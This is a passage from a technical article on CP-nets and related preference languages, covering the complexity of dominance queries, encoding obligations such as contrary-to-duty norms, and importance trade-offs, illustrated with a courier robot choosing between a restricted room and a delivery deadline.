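| t over t' | t' | t' becomes t |

Comparing two outcomes can be treated as a planning problem, with the supposedly worse outcome as the starting state and the supposedly better one as the goal. A plan exists exactly when the goal outcome dominates the starting one, and the plan is a flip sequence.

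These operators are steps in a proof, not physical actions the robot can take. The last one means only that a punctual outcome is better than the same outcome with a late delivery, not that a late robot can make itself punctual. A planning agent that uses a CP-net may therefore face two planning problems, one to reach outcomes in the world and another to compare them.

In the comparison problem, each operator changes a single variable. Its preconditions concern only that variable's current value and the values of its parents. The shape of the CP-net therefore largely determines how hard the comparison is.

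### How hard comparison is

A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving them. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers generally believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

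The following results are for dominance queries. In the first four rows, the variables are binary (two values each) and the graph is acyclic.

| Shape of the network | Difficulty of a dominance query |
|---|---|
| Tree: each variable has at most one parent | Quadratic time to construct the flip sequence, linear time to decide whether one exists |
| Polytree: no cycle even if the directions of the arrows are ignored | Polynomial time if the number of parents is bounded |
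| Directed-path singly connected: at most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| Any other acyclic graph | NP-hard in general, exact difficulty left open in 2004 |
| Any graph, cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Boutilier and colleagues proved the quadratic result for trees with an algorithm that works from the bottom of the network upwards. It sets aside any variable at the bottom that already has its target value, then flips a variable that can be improved and has no improvable variable below it, and repeats. On a binary tree, every flip it makes is necessary, so it never has to backtrack. For the query about qn'r and q'n'r', it finds the four flips listed above. They also showed that some queries on a simple chain need a number of flips proportional to n², so no method that writes out the sequence can take less than quadratic time in the worst case.

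Bigot and colleagues later reduced the time to linear by not writing out the sequence. Their method calculates how many times each variable can change value in it, using the fact that a child can switch back and forth only if its parent does too. This result covers the robot's network because the network is a forest, a collection of separate trees.

Polytrees allow a variable to have several parents, and then the choice of flip matters. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with evening dress. Someone prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. They prefer a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they do not. The task is to get from a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt to a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt. Changing the jacket first works, because changing the shirt to white then becomes an improvement. Changing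 the trousers to black first is also an improvement, but it makes the target unreachable, because no improving flip turns the trousers white again.

For polytrees with n variables and at most k parents per variable, the known bound is O(2²ᵏn²ᵏ⁺³). With two parents and twenty variables, this is about 20 billion steps, ignoring constant factors. Checking every flip of every outcome would take only about 21 million, so the polynomial guarantee is of little practical use at this size. The polynomial bound becomes the smaller of the two at around 35 variables.

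In a directed-path singly connected graph, there is at most one directed path from any variable to another. Every polytree meets this condition, but so do some other graphs. For example, if A and B are both parents of C and of D, the four arrows form a loop once their directions are ignored, so the graph is not a polytree, but it is still directed-path singly connected. Boutilier and colleagues proved that dominance testing is NP-complete for graphs of this kind, even with a low limit on the number of parents. The problem is in NP because no variable needs to flip more times than there are variables, so a flip sequence that proves dominance is short enough to check. With no limit on parents or paths, some acyclic networks need flip sequences of exponential length.

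Goldsmith and colleagues proved in 2008 that testing dominance and testing consistency are both PSPACE-complete when cycles are allowed. Boutilier and colleagues had turned comparisons into planning problems, and this proof turns planning problems into comparisons. It takes any STRIPS problem and adds a counter that every action advances, so that no series of actions can return to its starting point. It then splits each action into steps with one effect each and turns every step into a preference rule. Finally, it adds a second copy of each variable so that the rules cover every case without contradicting each other. One outcome dominates another in the finished network exactly when the original problem has a plan.

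Deciding whether one outcome dominates another remains PSPACE-complete even when the network is guaranteed to be consistent, and so does deciding whether two outcomes are incomparable. Deciding whether any undominated outcome exists is only NP-complete. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* says that dominance and consistency "can be NP-complete" in the general case, which understates the difficulty.

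The PSPACE result depends on how the network is written. Goldsmith and colleagues measure a network's size by its rules, which may contain compact logical conditions. In the final step of their construction, some variables depend on every other variable. Full tables for those variables would be exponentially large, so the proof does not carry over directly to networks that list every row of each table.

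Uncertain preferences also make comparison harder. The probability that an outcome is best can be computed in linear time, but Bigot and colleagues show that computing the probability that one outcome dominates another is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. This holds even when no variable has more than four parents.

### Dominance testing in practice

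Some queries can be answered faster than the worst case, and Boutilier and colleagues describe several ways to shorten the search. One, forward pruning, checks for each variable separately whether any series of permitted changes leads from its starting value to its target value. For the query from q'nt to qn't', no such series leads from t to t', so the search stops at once. Another, suffix fixing, lists the variables with parents before children. Once the variables at the end of the list match the target, the search leaves them unchanged. Neither method makes the search miss a valid sequence.

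*Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (Laing, Thwaites and Gosling, 2017) uses numerical ranks to shorten the search. Each outcome has a rank that rises with every improving flip, and each variable has a minimum amount by which such a flip must raise the rank. For each outcome it reaches, the search adds the outcome's rank to the minimum gains for all the variables that still differ from the target. If the total exceeds the target's rank, no improving sequence can lead from that outcome to the target, so the search drops it.

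The worked example concerns airline seats and has 24 possible outcomes. The query compares two seats on long-haul flights that differ in class and in whether the passenger pays for Wi-Fi. In units of one twenty-fourth, the starting outcome has a rank of 114 and the target has a rank of 121. Three flips are possible at first, with totals of 186, 123 and 121, so the search keeps only the last. At the next step the totals are 189, 123 and 121, and the search again keeps only one flip. The third step reaches the target.

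Laing and colleagues compared rank pruning with suffix fixing and with an earlier pruning method based on penalty scores, testing the methods separately and in every combination. For each network size, they generated 100 random acyclic networks and asked ten random queries of each. The binary networks had three to ten variables, and the multivalued networks had three to eight variables with up to five values each. Of the three methods used alone, rank pruning examined by far the fewest outcomes and took by far the least time. Adding another method always reduced the number of outcomes examined, but the extra checks sometimes took more time than they saved. The fastest combination was rank pruning with suffix fixing on binary networks and all three methods together on multivalued networks.

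These networks are small enough for a computer to search exhaustively, since ten binary variables give only 1,024 outcomes. The more useful finding is that the computation required for rank pruning grew more slowly with the number of variables than it did for the other two methods, although the experiments do not show how far this trend continues.

Limiting the length of the search is riskier. According to Laing and colleagues, experiments by Allen and colleagues on small binary networks suggested that no query on n variables needs more than ⌊(n + 1)²/4⌋ flips, where the brackets mean rounding down. For three variables, the limit is four, which is the number of flips in the robot's detour. The limit does not hold in general for variables with more than two values, nor for every binary network, since some need exponentially long sequences.

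Another approach is to give the query to a model checker, a program that determines whether a system can reach a given state. The outcomes are the states, and the improving flips are the transitions. Laing and colleagues note that the published tests of this approach, from 2010, used only binary variables, so its performance on larger domains is unclear.

The pruning method's numerical ranks do not turn the CP-net into a utility function. An outcome always ranks higher than any outcome it dominates, but it can also rank higher than outcomes it does not dominate. Equal ranks do not imply indifference, because two incomparable outcomes can have the same rank.

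### The best outcome under hard constraints

The forward sweep can handle a fixed value, but not a constraint that links several variables. If the only route fast enough for an on-time delivery crosses the restricted room, the robot can be punctual or stay out of it, but not both. This rules out qn't and qnt and leaves six feasible outcomes. The sweep still returns qn't, which the robot cannot achieve.

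For such cases, Boutilier and colleagues developed a branch-and-bound algorithm in 2003. Branch and bound means building assignments one value at a time and abandoning partial assignments that cannot lead to anything useful. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a variable whose parents all have values, and try its own values from best to worst.
2. After each choice, work out what the constraints now imply for the other variables. Abandon the choice if it breaks a constraint.
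3. Also abandon the choice if it leaves constraints at least as tight as those left by a better value of the same variable. Any solution found this way would remain feasible with the better value, and would improve.
4. If the remaining variables fall into groups that neither arrows nor constraints connect, solve each group separately.
5. Compare each complete solution with those already kept, and keep it unless one of them dominates it.

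The first solution the algorithm finds is always undominated. Any later solution differs from it on at least one variable. At the first such variable in the search order, the two solutions agree on all of the variable's ancestors, and the earlier solution has the better value because the algorithm tries better values first. By the ordering test, the later solution therefore cannot dominate the earlier one. The same holds for every later pair, so the algorithm never has to withdraw a solution it has kept. An agent can stop the search at any time and rely on every solution it has kept so far.

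Finding one undominated outcome requires no dominance queries. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that the task is, in a sense, no harder than finding an outcome that meets the constraints. However, they note that the algorithm must assign values to parent variables before their children, which may be a poor order for solving the constraints.

Finding all the undominated outcomes takes more computation, partly because their number can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The algorithm also has to compare each new solution with those already kept, since it may be worse than one of them, and each comparison may require a full dominance query. The linear-time ordering test can sometimes make that query unnecessary. If it shows that the new solution can be ranked above a kept one, the kept one does not dominate it.

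On the robot's problem, suppose that the algorithm starts with Q:

- It tries q first. The constraint then forces t', and the best value of N is n', so the first solution is qn't'. Changing N to n would relax no constraint, so the algorithm skips it.
- It then tries q'. This permits an on-time delivery, so the algorithm cannot skip it. The best values of N and T are now n and t, which gives q'nt.
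- It compares q'nt with qn't'. The ordering test allows q'nt to go above qn't' because of T, so the algorithm keeps both.
- It skips the remaining values of N and T, since they would only make the second solution worse.

Two of the six feasible outcomes remain. In one, the agent stays out, stays silent and arrives late. In the other, it enters, notifies the staff and arrives on time. The designers' stated preferences don't rank either outcome above the other.

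Stopping after the first solution would be a mistake here, even for an agent that needs only one outcome. Neither Q nor T has a parent, so the algorithm could also have started with T. It would then have tried t first, which forces q', and its first solution would have been q'nt. Both solutions are undominated, so the arbitrary order in which a programmer listed the two variables would determine whether the robot enters the restricted room. To avoid this, the agent can compute both outcomes and ask a person to choose, or the designers can state in advance whether the room or the deadline matters more.

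## Encoding obligations and permissions

The courier robot's tables for the room and for notification could have been derived from three rules: stay out of the room, notify the staff if you enter, and do not notify them if you stay out. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, by Calegari, Loreggia, Lorini, Rossi and Sartor, gives a procedure for turning such rules into a network. The authors assume that an obligation expresses a social preference for complying over not complying, other things being equal.

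### From norms to tables

The procedure accepts only norms that require or permit one value of one variable, although a norm's condition can join several values with "and". In the paper, O(d|f) means "if there is a dog, there must be a fence", with the condition first. The formulas below put the duty first, as is more usual in deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), so the same norm becomes O(f|d).

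The paper's example is a town of cat lovers called Cattown. Its mayor, Mary, forbids dogs and leaves people free to keep a cat or not. A house with a dog must have a fence, a house without one must not, and any fence must be white. Mary has made no rule about bobcats. The translation has five steps:

1. Each matter becomes a variable with two values: dog (D), fence (F), white (W), cat (C) and bobcat (B).
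2. Each variable in a norm's condition becomes a parent of the variable that the norm governs. D is therefore a parent of F, and F is a parent of W.
3. An obligation becomes a row with a strict preference.
4. A liberty, which is permission both to do something and not to do it, becomes a row in which the two values tie.
5. A variable that no norm governs gets an empty table.

With a prime for "no" or "not", the result is:

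| Variable | Parent | When | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | none | always | d' over d |
| F | D | d | f over f' |
| F | D | d' | f' over f |
| W | F | f | w over w' |
| W | F | f' | blank |
| C | none | always | c ∼ c' |
| B | none | always | blank |

One-way permissions have no row of their own, because the authors assume that each follows from an obligation or a liberty.

Standard CP-nets do not allow blank rows in their tables. In *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets*, Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues (2022) therefore moved the translation to generalised CP-nets, whose tables may be incomplete. These tables may also contain contradictory rows, so designers still have to check that the network is consistent.

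### Duties that begin with a violation

The duty to fence in a dog is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only to people who have already broken the ban on dogs. Such duties are common in law. For example, a contract may require a supplier who delivers late to inform the buyer and pay a penalty.

Standard deontic logic cannot represent them properly. It divides possible worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, and something is obligatory only if it is true in every ideal world. No ideal Cattown has a dog, so none has a fence, and there can be no obligation to have one. Writing Mary's rules as ordinary if-then statements leads to a contradiction as soon as somebody gets a dog:

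- There must be no dog, and it must be the case that if there is no dog, there is no fence. Therefore, there must be no fence.
- If there is a dog, there must be a fence. There is a dog. Therefore, there must be a fence.

The logic does not allow conflicting obligations, which makes a sensible set of statements inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same contradiction for a broken promise. Moving the "must" inside or outside one of the conditionals removes the contradiction, but then one statement follows from another, even though the statements seem independent.

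Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, trace the failure to the lack of any grades among non-ideal worlds. A ranking supplies those grades. For dogs and fences, Mary's tables give

d'f' ≻ d'f ≻ df ≻ df'.

A fenced dog is better than an unfenced one but worse than no dog. This is the same order as the robot's, with the dog in place of entering the room and the fence in place of notification.

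A table row that prefers having no dog still applies to someone who has one. Prakken and Sergot argue that this is essential, because violating a duty does not cancel it. In their example, a holiday cottage must have no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. An inland owner with a white fence has obeyed the colour rule but still owes the fine for having a fence, while a seaside owner with the same fence owes nothing. A network can distinguish these cases because the seaside exception changes a row in the fence's own table, whereas the colour rule is in a different table.

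Adding colour to the Cattown example exposes a gap. W needs a value even when there is no fence, and the blank row prevents any change of W in that case. As a result, "no dog, no fence, not white" is not ranked above "no dog, white fence", although the second breaks a rule and the first breaks none. Loreggia and colleagues recognise that outcomes of this kind go unranked and suggest a liberty to choose any colour when there is no fence. With that row filled in, the order from best to worst is:

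1. No dog and no fence.
2. No dog and a white fence.
3. Either no dog and a fence of another colour, or a dog and a white fence. The network does not rank these two against each other.
4. A dog and a fence of another colour.
5. A dog and no fence.

### Permission and silence

Legal theorists distinguish strong permission, which a norm grants explicitly, from weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition. Standard deontic logic has a single notion of permission, under which something is permitted if it is true in at least one ideal world. The CP-net translation represents strong permission as indifference and weak permission as incomparability. For example, if a norm explicitly permits keeping a cat but no norm covers bobcats, the CP-net ranks keeping a cat equal to not keeping one and leaves keeping a bobcat unranked against not keeping one.

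The distinction between weak and strong permission helps to explain a dispute in Cattown. John wants a bobcat and thinks he is allowed one because nothing forbids it. Mary thinks he should have asked first. John has weak permission but not strong permission. Both of them could accept this, but they would still have to decide which kind a resident needs.

Using incomparability to represent matters that no norm regulates leaves too many pairs of outcomes unranked. If the table for B is empty, no improving flip can change B, so no outcome with a bobcat is ranked against any outcome without one. For example, a household with a bobcat and no dog is not ranked above a household with an unfenced dog and no bobcat, although only the second breaks any rule. The five variables give 32 outcomes and 496 pairs, of which 256 differ on B. One unregulated matter therefore leaves more than half of all pairs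 unranked, and an agent in a real town would meet many such matters.

Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor (2022), in *Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic*, instead treat whatever is not explicitly forbidden as permitted, so the values of every unregulated variable are tied. This restores the lost comparisons, but it removes the distinction between strong and weak permission and settles the bobcat question in John's favour. For a planning agent, a practical compromise is to leave unregulated variables out of the network and list them separately.

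Explicit liberties can also make a network inconsistent. Suppose Mary repeals the ban on dogs and makes them optional, but keeps both fence rules. Her network becomes inconsistent, just as the robot's did when the hospital lifted the restriction on its room. Yet "keep a dog or not, and have a fence only if you do" is a reasonable law. The ceteris paribus reading makes some sensible combinations of liberties and duties contradictory, so the 2020 paper's conclusion that norms translate into CP-nets without loss of meaning is too strong.

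### A logic of ceteris paribus duties

Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor also build a full deontic logic on the same idea. In their logic, A is obligatory if A is possible and making it true always improves the outcome when all variables that do not appear in A stay the same. A is permitted if making it true under the same condition never makes the outcome worse. CP-nets correspond to the part of this logic in which every duty concerns a single variable.

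The logic avoids Ross's paradox. In standard deontic logic, "you ought to post the letter" implies "you ought to post the letter or burn it", because every world where you post the letter is also one where you post or burn it. Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor show that this implication fails in their logic by ranking the outcomes, from best to worst, as posting without burning, doing neither, doing both, and burning without posting. Posting is better than not posting whether or not you burn the letter, so the first statement is true. But doing neither is better than two of the three outcomes in which you post or burn the letter, so the second is false.

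A drawback is that the logic can treat logically equivalent duties differently. "If p then q, and q" is equivalent to "q", but it mentions p, so the logic no longer holds p fixed and the result may differ. The authors think this may be acceptable if obligations are like commands, because a command need not extend to every equivalent description. For readers who disagree, they offer a variant that holds fixed only the variables that cannot affect whether A is true.

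Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor's treatment of Forrester's paradox is less convincing. The paradox concerns three statements that seem to be consistent: you must not kill, if you kill you must kill gently, and killing gently is killing. They treat "kill" and "kill gently" as separate variables and exclude the impossible outcome in which someone kills gently without killing. This makes the three statements consistent, but in their own example, gentle killing ties with not killing. The logic would also allow gentle killing to rank higher, because the ban on killing compares only outcomes that agree on "kill gently", and the outcome it would compare with gentle killing is the one they excluded.

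A better choice of variables avoids this problem. If the second variable is the manner of killing, "gently" can be combined with not killing, just as "white" could be combined with having no fence. The ban then applies to gentle killing too, and not killing ranks highest.

Designers should also check what the translation does when a norm's condition is false. Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor fill that row of the preference table with the opposite preference, so "if there is a dog, there must be a fence" also produces "if there is no dog, there must be no fence". Mary wanted both rules, but for "if you promised to attend, attend", the same procedure would add a duty to stay away from every event you had not promised to attend. The 2020 translation is safer because it leaves the row blank.

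### Chisholm's case

The best-known test for any account of contrary-to-duty obligations comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963. Jones ought to go and help the neighbours. If Jones goes, Jones ought to tell them. If Jones does not go, Jones ought not to tell them. Jones does not go. With G for going and T for telling, the norms become:

| Variable | Parent | When | Preference |
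|---|---|---|---|
| G | none | always | g over g' |
| T | G | g | t over t' |
| T | G | g' | t' over t |

The order is gt ≻ gt' ≻ g't' ≻ g't.

This encoding meets several of the requirements for a solution that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the logicians Carmo and Jones. The norms are consistent, none follows from the others, and both conditionals have the same form. The encoding also still shows that not going is a violation, because G's row remains.

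The network avoids the contradiction because it separates the best outcome overall from the best outcome given that Jones is not going. With nothing fixed, the forward sweep returns gt, in which Jones goes and tells the neighbours, and with G fixed at g', it returns g't', in which Jones does neither. Loreggia and colleagues call the second inference factual detachment. They add that their model does not support deontic detachment, which would combine "Jones ought to go" with "if Jones goes, Jones ought to tell" to derive an unconditional duty to tell. Telling is part of the best outcome, but it is preferred only if Jones goes.

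Designers should let the agent treat a fact as fixed only when the agent can no longer change it. The encyclopedia reports an objection by the philosopher Decew that a fact must be settled, not merely true, before a new duty follows from it. As long as Jones can still go, Jones ought to go and tell the neighbours. If the agent fixed G at g' as soon as it decided not to go, it could escape a duty by planning to break it.

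The order also ranks going without telling above staying without telling, because a parent variable takes priority over its child. Chisholm's sentences do not obviously support this comparison, and some people would disagree with it, since an unannounced visitor may be more trouble than no visitor. The problem is more serious in a hospital. Suppose a robot ought to deliver a medicine, ought to check the patient's identity if it delivers, and ought to leave the patient alone if it does not. These norms have the same tables as Chisholm's, so the network ranks delivering without checking above not delivering, although many designers would want the reverse.

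To get the reverse, they have to make G depend on T as well, so that going is better only if Jones tells. The resulting cycle is consistent, as with the robot's room and notification. But the network has two undominated outcomes, gt and g't', and does not rank them. It also no longer encodes the unconditional duty to go. The hospital's designers can no longer express that a checked delivery is better than leaving the patient alone without the medicine.

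This difficulty comes from the ceteris paribus reading and does not affect every way of basing duties on a ranking. In the older approach of Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, which Prakken and Sergot extend, "given A, it ought to be that B" means that B is true in the best worlds where A is true. Take the ranking that the dissenting designers want:

gt ≻ g't' ≻ gt' ≻ g't.

The best world overall is one in which Jones goes. The best world in which he goes is one in which he tells, and the best world in which he does not go is one in which he stays silent. All three of Chisholm's norms are therefore true on this reading. However, they constrain only the best worlds in each group, so they do not determine whether going unannounced is better than staying silently at home, and the rest of the ranking has to be supplied separately.

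The designers could also replace "one should go" with "one should go and tell". In the logic of Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, that duty is true under the dissenting ranking, because gt ranks above every alternative. A CP-net cannot express the duty, because it concerns two variables at once. If the designers merged G and T into one variable, the network could store the ranking, but it would no longer have a separate table for each matter that the norms govern.

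In *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, Saint Croix and Thomason argue that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems. These include conditional duties and the way the meaning of an unconditional "ought" shifts with context. CP-nets handle conditional duties well, but they give "Jones ought to go" one strict meaning, that going is better than not going even if Jones tells nobody.

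### Alternatives, exceptions and conflicts

The limit of one variable per duty also affects duties that offer a choice. Loreggia and colleagues consider a town where a dog must have either a fence or a leash. They encode this as an obligation to use a leash if there is a dog and no fence, and another to have a fence if there is a dog and no leash. Fence and leash become parents of each other, which creates a cycle, though a consistent one. But these two rows alone do not even rank having both against having neither, so the designers also need to add liberties for cases where the dog already has a fence or a leash. For dog owners, a fence, a leash and both then tie, and all three are better than neither.

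Exceptions require more work by hand. The philosopher John Horty gives an example with three rules of etiquette: do not eat with your fingers, put your napkin on your lap, and if the dish is asparagus, eat with your fingers. The napkin rule is easy to encode because its row applies to every dish. The two finger rules conflict when asparagus is served, because the first is unconditional and so covers asparagus too. The designers must notice this conflict and restrict the first rule to other dishes before they fill in the table.

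Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, shows that the best-worlds approach has a different problem with the same example. Nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but everybody does in the best worlds where asparagus is served, so no best world contains asparagus. The logic therefore wrongly concludes that diners ought not to be served it. A CP-net with a corrected finger table and an empty asparagus table avoids this conclusion, but it leaves correct behaviour with asparagus unranked against correct behaviour without it.

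Parent's solution ranks worlds by how normal they are and, separately, by how good they are. In the ranking by goodness, a diner who eats asparagus by hand does not violate the general rule, because the diner is obeying a more specific rule that conflicts with it. Asparagus eaten by hand therefore ranks equal to another dish eaten with cutlery. Parent also adds a condition to stop contrary-to-duty obligations from acting as exceptions, so "if you kill, kill gently" doesn't override the ban on killing. CP-nets have no comparable way to decide which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

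Other researchers work directly with the rules instead of ranking outcomes. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a manager who ought to review a budget and ought not to submit it unreviewed. The logic derives the duty not to submit from the fact that the manager has not reviewed the budget. The duty to review holds without any assumptions about the facts. This may be enough for an agent that only needs to know its current duties, but an agent choosing between plans that each break some rule also needs to know which result is least bad.

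A CP-net provides that comparison only between linked norms. If one norm's condition mentions what a second norm governs, the translation adds an arrow that gives the second norm, the parent, priority, even if the people who drafted the rules intended none. Two unconditional duties, such as the robot's duties to stay out of the restricted room and to deliver on time, have no arrow between them, so neither takes priority.

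## Stating which goal or norm matters more

When the only fast route crosses the restricted room, the courier robot has two undominated outcomes. It can stay out, stay silent and arrive late (qn't'), or enter, notify the staff and arrive on time (q'nt). The designers may well think the room matters more than the deadline. A CP-net cannot record this, but several related languages can. They differ in whether a variable can outrank only one other variable or a whole set of them, and in how much computation comparing two outcomes takes.

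### Importance between two variables

Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2006), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, add statements of relative importance to CP-nets and call the result a TCP-net, where the T stands for trade-offs. A variable X is more important than a variable Y, written X ▷ Y, if a better value of X is worth any change in Y, other things being equal. Formally, for every assignment w to the remaining variables, whenever x₁ is better than x₂ given w,

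x₁y₁w ≻ x₂y₂w for all values y₁ and y₂ of Y.

The diagram shows this as an importance arc, a second kind of arrow that runs from X to Y.

Suppose the robot's designers add an importance arc from Q to T. With N fixed at n, the arc gives qnt' ≻ q'nt. N's table gives qn't' ≻ qnt', so qn't' ≻ q'nt, and the robot should stay out and arrive late. The arc settles four of the six pairs that the CP-net left unranked. In each of the other two, Q has the same value in both outcomes, and the choice is between giving the right notification and arriving on time.

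The designers might want to settle those two pairs differently. A needless notification is a small nuisance, so if the robot stays out, punctuality should matter more. An unannounced entry could startle someone, so if the robot enters, notification should matter more. A TCP-net records this in a conditional importance table, attached to an undirected link between N and T:

| When | More important |
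|---|---|
| q | T over N |
| q' | N over T |

All 28 pairs now have a ranking:

qn't ≻ qnt ≻ qn't' ≻ qnt' ≻ q'nt ≻ q'nt' ≻ q'n't ≻ q'n't'

Designers may leave rows of such a table blank. In one example, a traveller flying from Israel to the United States says whether a stopover or the ticket class matters more for KLM day flights and for British Airways flights by day and by night, but says nothing about KLM night flights.

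Importance statements don't change which outcome is best overall, so the forward sweep ignores them. They matter when constraints rule that outcome out. Brafman and colleagues return to the person who prefers a black jacket and black trousers. Suppose the only clean clothes are a black velvet jacket, white velvet trousers, a white silk jacket and black silk trousers, and velvet must not be worn with silk. The choice then depends on whether the jacket or the trousers matter more.

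Importance arcs also remove an arbitrary choice from the search for feasible outcomes. The branch-and-bound method for CP-nets could start with either Q or T, and its first solution depended on which it took. Brafman and colleagues' version for TCP-nets must start with a variable that has no parent and that no other variable outranks, even conditionally. For the robot, only Q qualifies, so the first solution is qn't'. The algorithm later discards q'nt because qn't' dominates it.

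Importance is a strong claim when Y has more than two values, because it covers "any change in Y". If T could be "on time", "ten minutes late" or "two hours late", the arc from Q to T would make staying out worth a two-hour delay. Designers who would accept a ten-minute delay but not a two-hour one cannot use the arc. They can instead merge the two variables and rank the six combinations directly, as Brafman and colleagues suggest for such cases.

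### When importance statements conflict

Importance statements can contradict the preference tables even if each seems reasonable. Suppose the designers decide that the relative importance of the room and the deadline should depend on notification. Staff who receive a notification will come to the room, where the robot would be in their way, so the room matters more if the robot has notified them. If it has stayed silent, punctuality matters more. Together with N's table, this gives:

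- qnt' ≻ q'nt, because the room matters more after a notification.
- q'nt ≻ q'n't, because notifying is better when the robot enters.
- q'n't ≻ qn't', because punctuality matters more when the robot is silent.
- qn't' ≻ qnt', because silence is better when the robot stays out.

The outcome qnt' would have to be better than itself, so no ranking satisfies the network.

Brafman and colleagues give a test that rules out such cases:

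1. Draw an arrow from each parent to its child and from each more important variable to the less important one.
2. For each pair with a conditional importance table, draw arrows to both variables from every variable that the table depends on.
3. For each combination of values of those deciding variables, orient the conditional links as the tables dictate, and look for a cycle.

If no combination produces a cycle, the network is conditionally acyclic and some ranking satisfies it. The contradictory network fails because Q is N's parent, while N helps determine Q's importance, so arrows run both ways between them. The earlier network passes, and its order of importance is Q, T, N if the robot stays out and Q, N, T if it enters. The test corrects an error that Nic Wilson found in the first definition, published in *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* (Brafman and Domshlak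 2002, online 2013).

With ten yes-or-no deciding variables, a direct check examines 1,024 graphs. No fast general method is known, since finding a combination that creates a cycle is NP-complete even when each conditional table depends on only one variable. For yes-or-no variables, the check takes polynomial time if the graph has few potential cycles and no table depends on more than two variables. Brafman and colleagues expect real tables to be small, because people rarely attach a long list of conditions when they say that one thing matters more than another.

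### One goal against several

Suppose the robot makes two deliveries per shift. T₁ records whether the medicine is on time, and T₂ whether a blood sample is. The designers state that whether the robot enters the room matters more than whether the medicine is on time, and more than whether the sample is, so they draw importance arcs from Q to T₁ and T₂. Leaving notification aside, should the robot stay out and make both deliveries late (qt₁'t₂'), or enter and make both on time (q't₁t₂)?

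The TCP-net leaves this pair unranked, although the designers might assume that they have already answered the question. Brafman and colleagues prove that a TCP-net ranks one outcome above another only if a sequence of permitted flips leads from the worse to the better. A permitted flip either improves one variable or improves one while worsening a less important one. In this example, the first kind satisfies one more goal and the second exchanges one satisfied goal for another, so the number of satisfied goals never falls along a sequence. Entering satisfies two goals and staying out satisfies one, so no sequence leads from entering to staying out. Adding an importance statement between the two deliveries would not change this. Weighted sums that respect both existing importance statements can also favour either outcome. Weights of 3, 2 and 2, for example, favour entering.

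The designers need to say that Q outranks T₁ and T₂ together. Wilson (2004), in *Extending CP-Nets with Stronger Conditional Preference Statements*, provides a language for this. A conditional preference theory, or CP-theory, is a set of statements of the form

u : x ≻ x' [W]

which means that, given u, x is better than x' whatever the values of the variables in W, provided that everything else is equal. For any assignment t to the variables not mentioned, and any two assignments w and w' to W,

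tuxw ≻ tux'w'.

If W is empty, the statement is an ordinary CP-net preference, and if W contains one variable, it is an importance statement of the kind found in TCP-nets. The statement q ≻ q' [T₁, T₂] lets both deliveries vary at once, so it directly ranks qt₁'t₂' above q't₁t₂, which the separate statements q ≻ q' [T₁] and q ≻ q' [T₂] do not.

*Logical conditional preference theories* (Cornelio, Loreggia and Saraswat, 2015) shows the difference by writing preferences as rules in a logic program. The rule for "I prefer fish to meat, all else being equal" compares fish and dessert X with meat and the same dessert X. The rule for "I prefer fish to meat, no matter what the dessert is" compares fish and dessert X with meat and any dessert Y.

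Freeing variables can also settle a case that the original CP-net left open. In that case, entering the room violated one preference, and staying out violated two lower ones, about notification and making a record. If the designers free the record in Q's statement, staying out ranks higher. One statement that frees variables can also replace many specific comparisons. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, Fargier and Mengin (2021) write out a preference that frees n yes-or-no variables without using the brackets, and need 3ⁿ statements, or 59,049 for ten variables.

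To check a CP-theory for consistency, designers draw a graph with arrows from parents to children and from each variable to those it outranks. If the graph has no cycle, they only have to check that no variable's own statements together imply that one of its values is better than itself. According to Cornelio and colleagues, this takes time proportional to the number of variables times the square of the number of statements.

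Brafman and colleagues consider it too strong for most purposes to give one variable full priority over a set of others, because an outcome that is slightly better on that variable is then preferred however badly it does on the rest. They also suspect that people are less comfortable stating the importance of sets, but say this needs testing. For a norm such as staying out of the room, full priority may be what the designers mean. The norm then acts like a hard constraint whenever some feasible outcome satisfies it, but the robot still has a ranking to follow when none does. Before giving the norm full priority, the designers should ask whether they would still want the robot to stay out of the room if that made ten deliveries late.

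Suppose ten punctual deliveries would outweigh staying out but two would not. Pairwise importance leaves the case of two deliveries undecided, while full priority ranks staying out above even all ten. In the broader language that Fargier and Mengin study, a single statement can compare outcomes that differ in several variables. In their example, a traveller who is leaving now would rather fly to the second-choice city than drive to the favourite. This settles one trade-off without making the means of travel more important than the city in general. The robot's designers could likewise state that qt₁'t₂' is better than q't₁t₂, with all other deliveries equal. With ten deliveries they would need 45 such statements, one for each pair, and one more to say that ten punctual deliveries outweigh staying out.

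### Lexicographic preference trees

A lexicographic order consults the most important variable first and moves to the next only in a tie. A lexicographic preference tree lets the order of the later variables depend on the values of the earlier ones. For the robot with one delivery, the designers could draw this tree:

- **Start with Q:** q is better than q'.
- **If both outcomes have q:** compare T, then N, with n' better than n.
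- **If both outcomes have q':** compare N, with n better than n', then T.

To compare qnt with qn't', the robot starts at the root. Both outcomes have q, so it follows that branch to T, where they differ. The first is on time, so it is better, and the robot doesn't need to look at N. This tree ranks the eight outcomes in the same order as the TCP-net with the conditional importance table, but the robot doesn't have to search for a sequence of flips.

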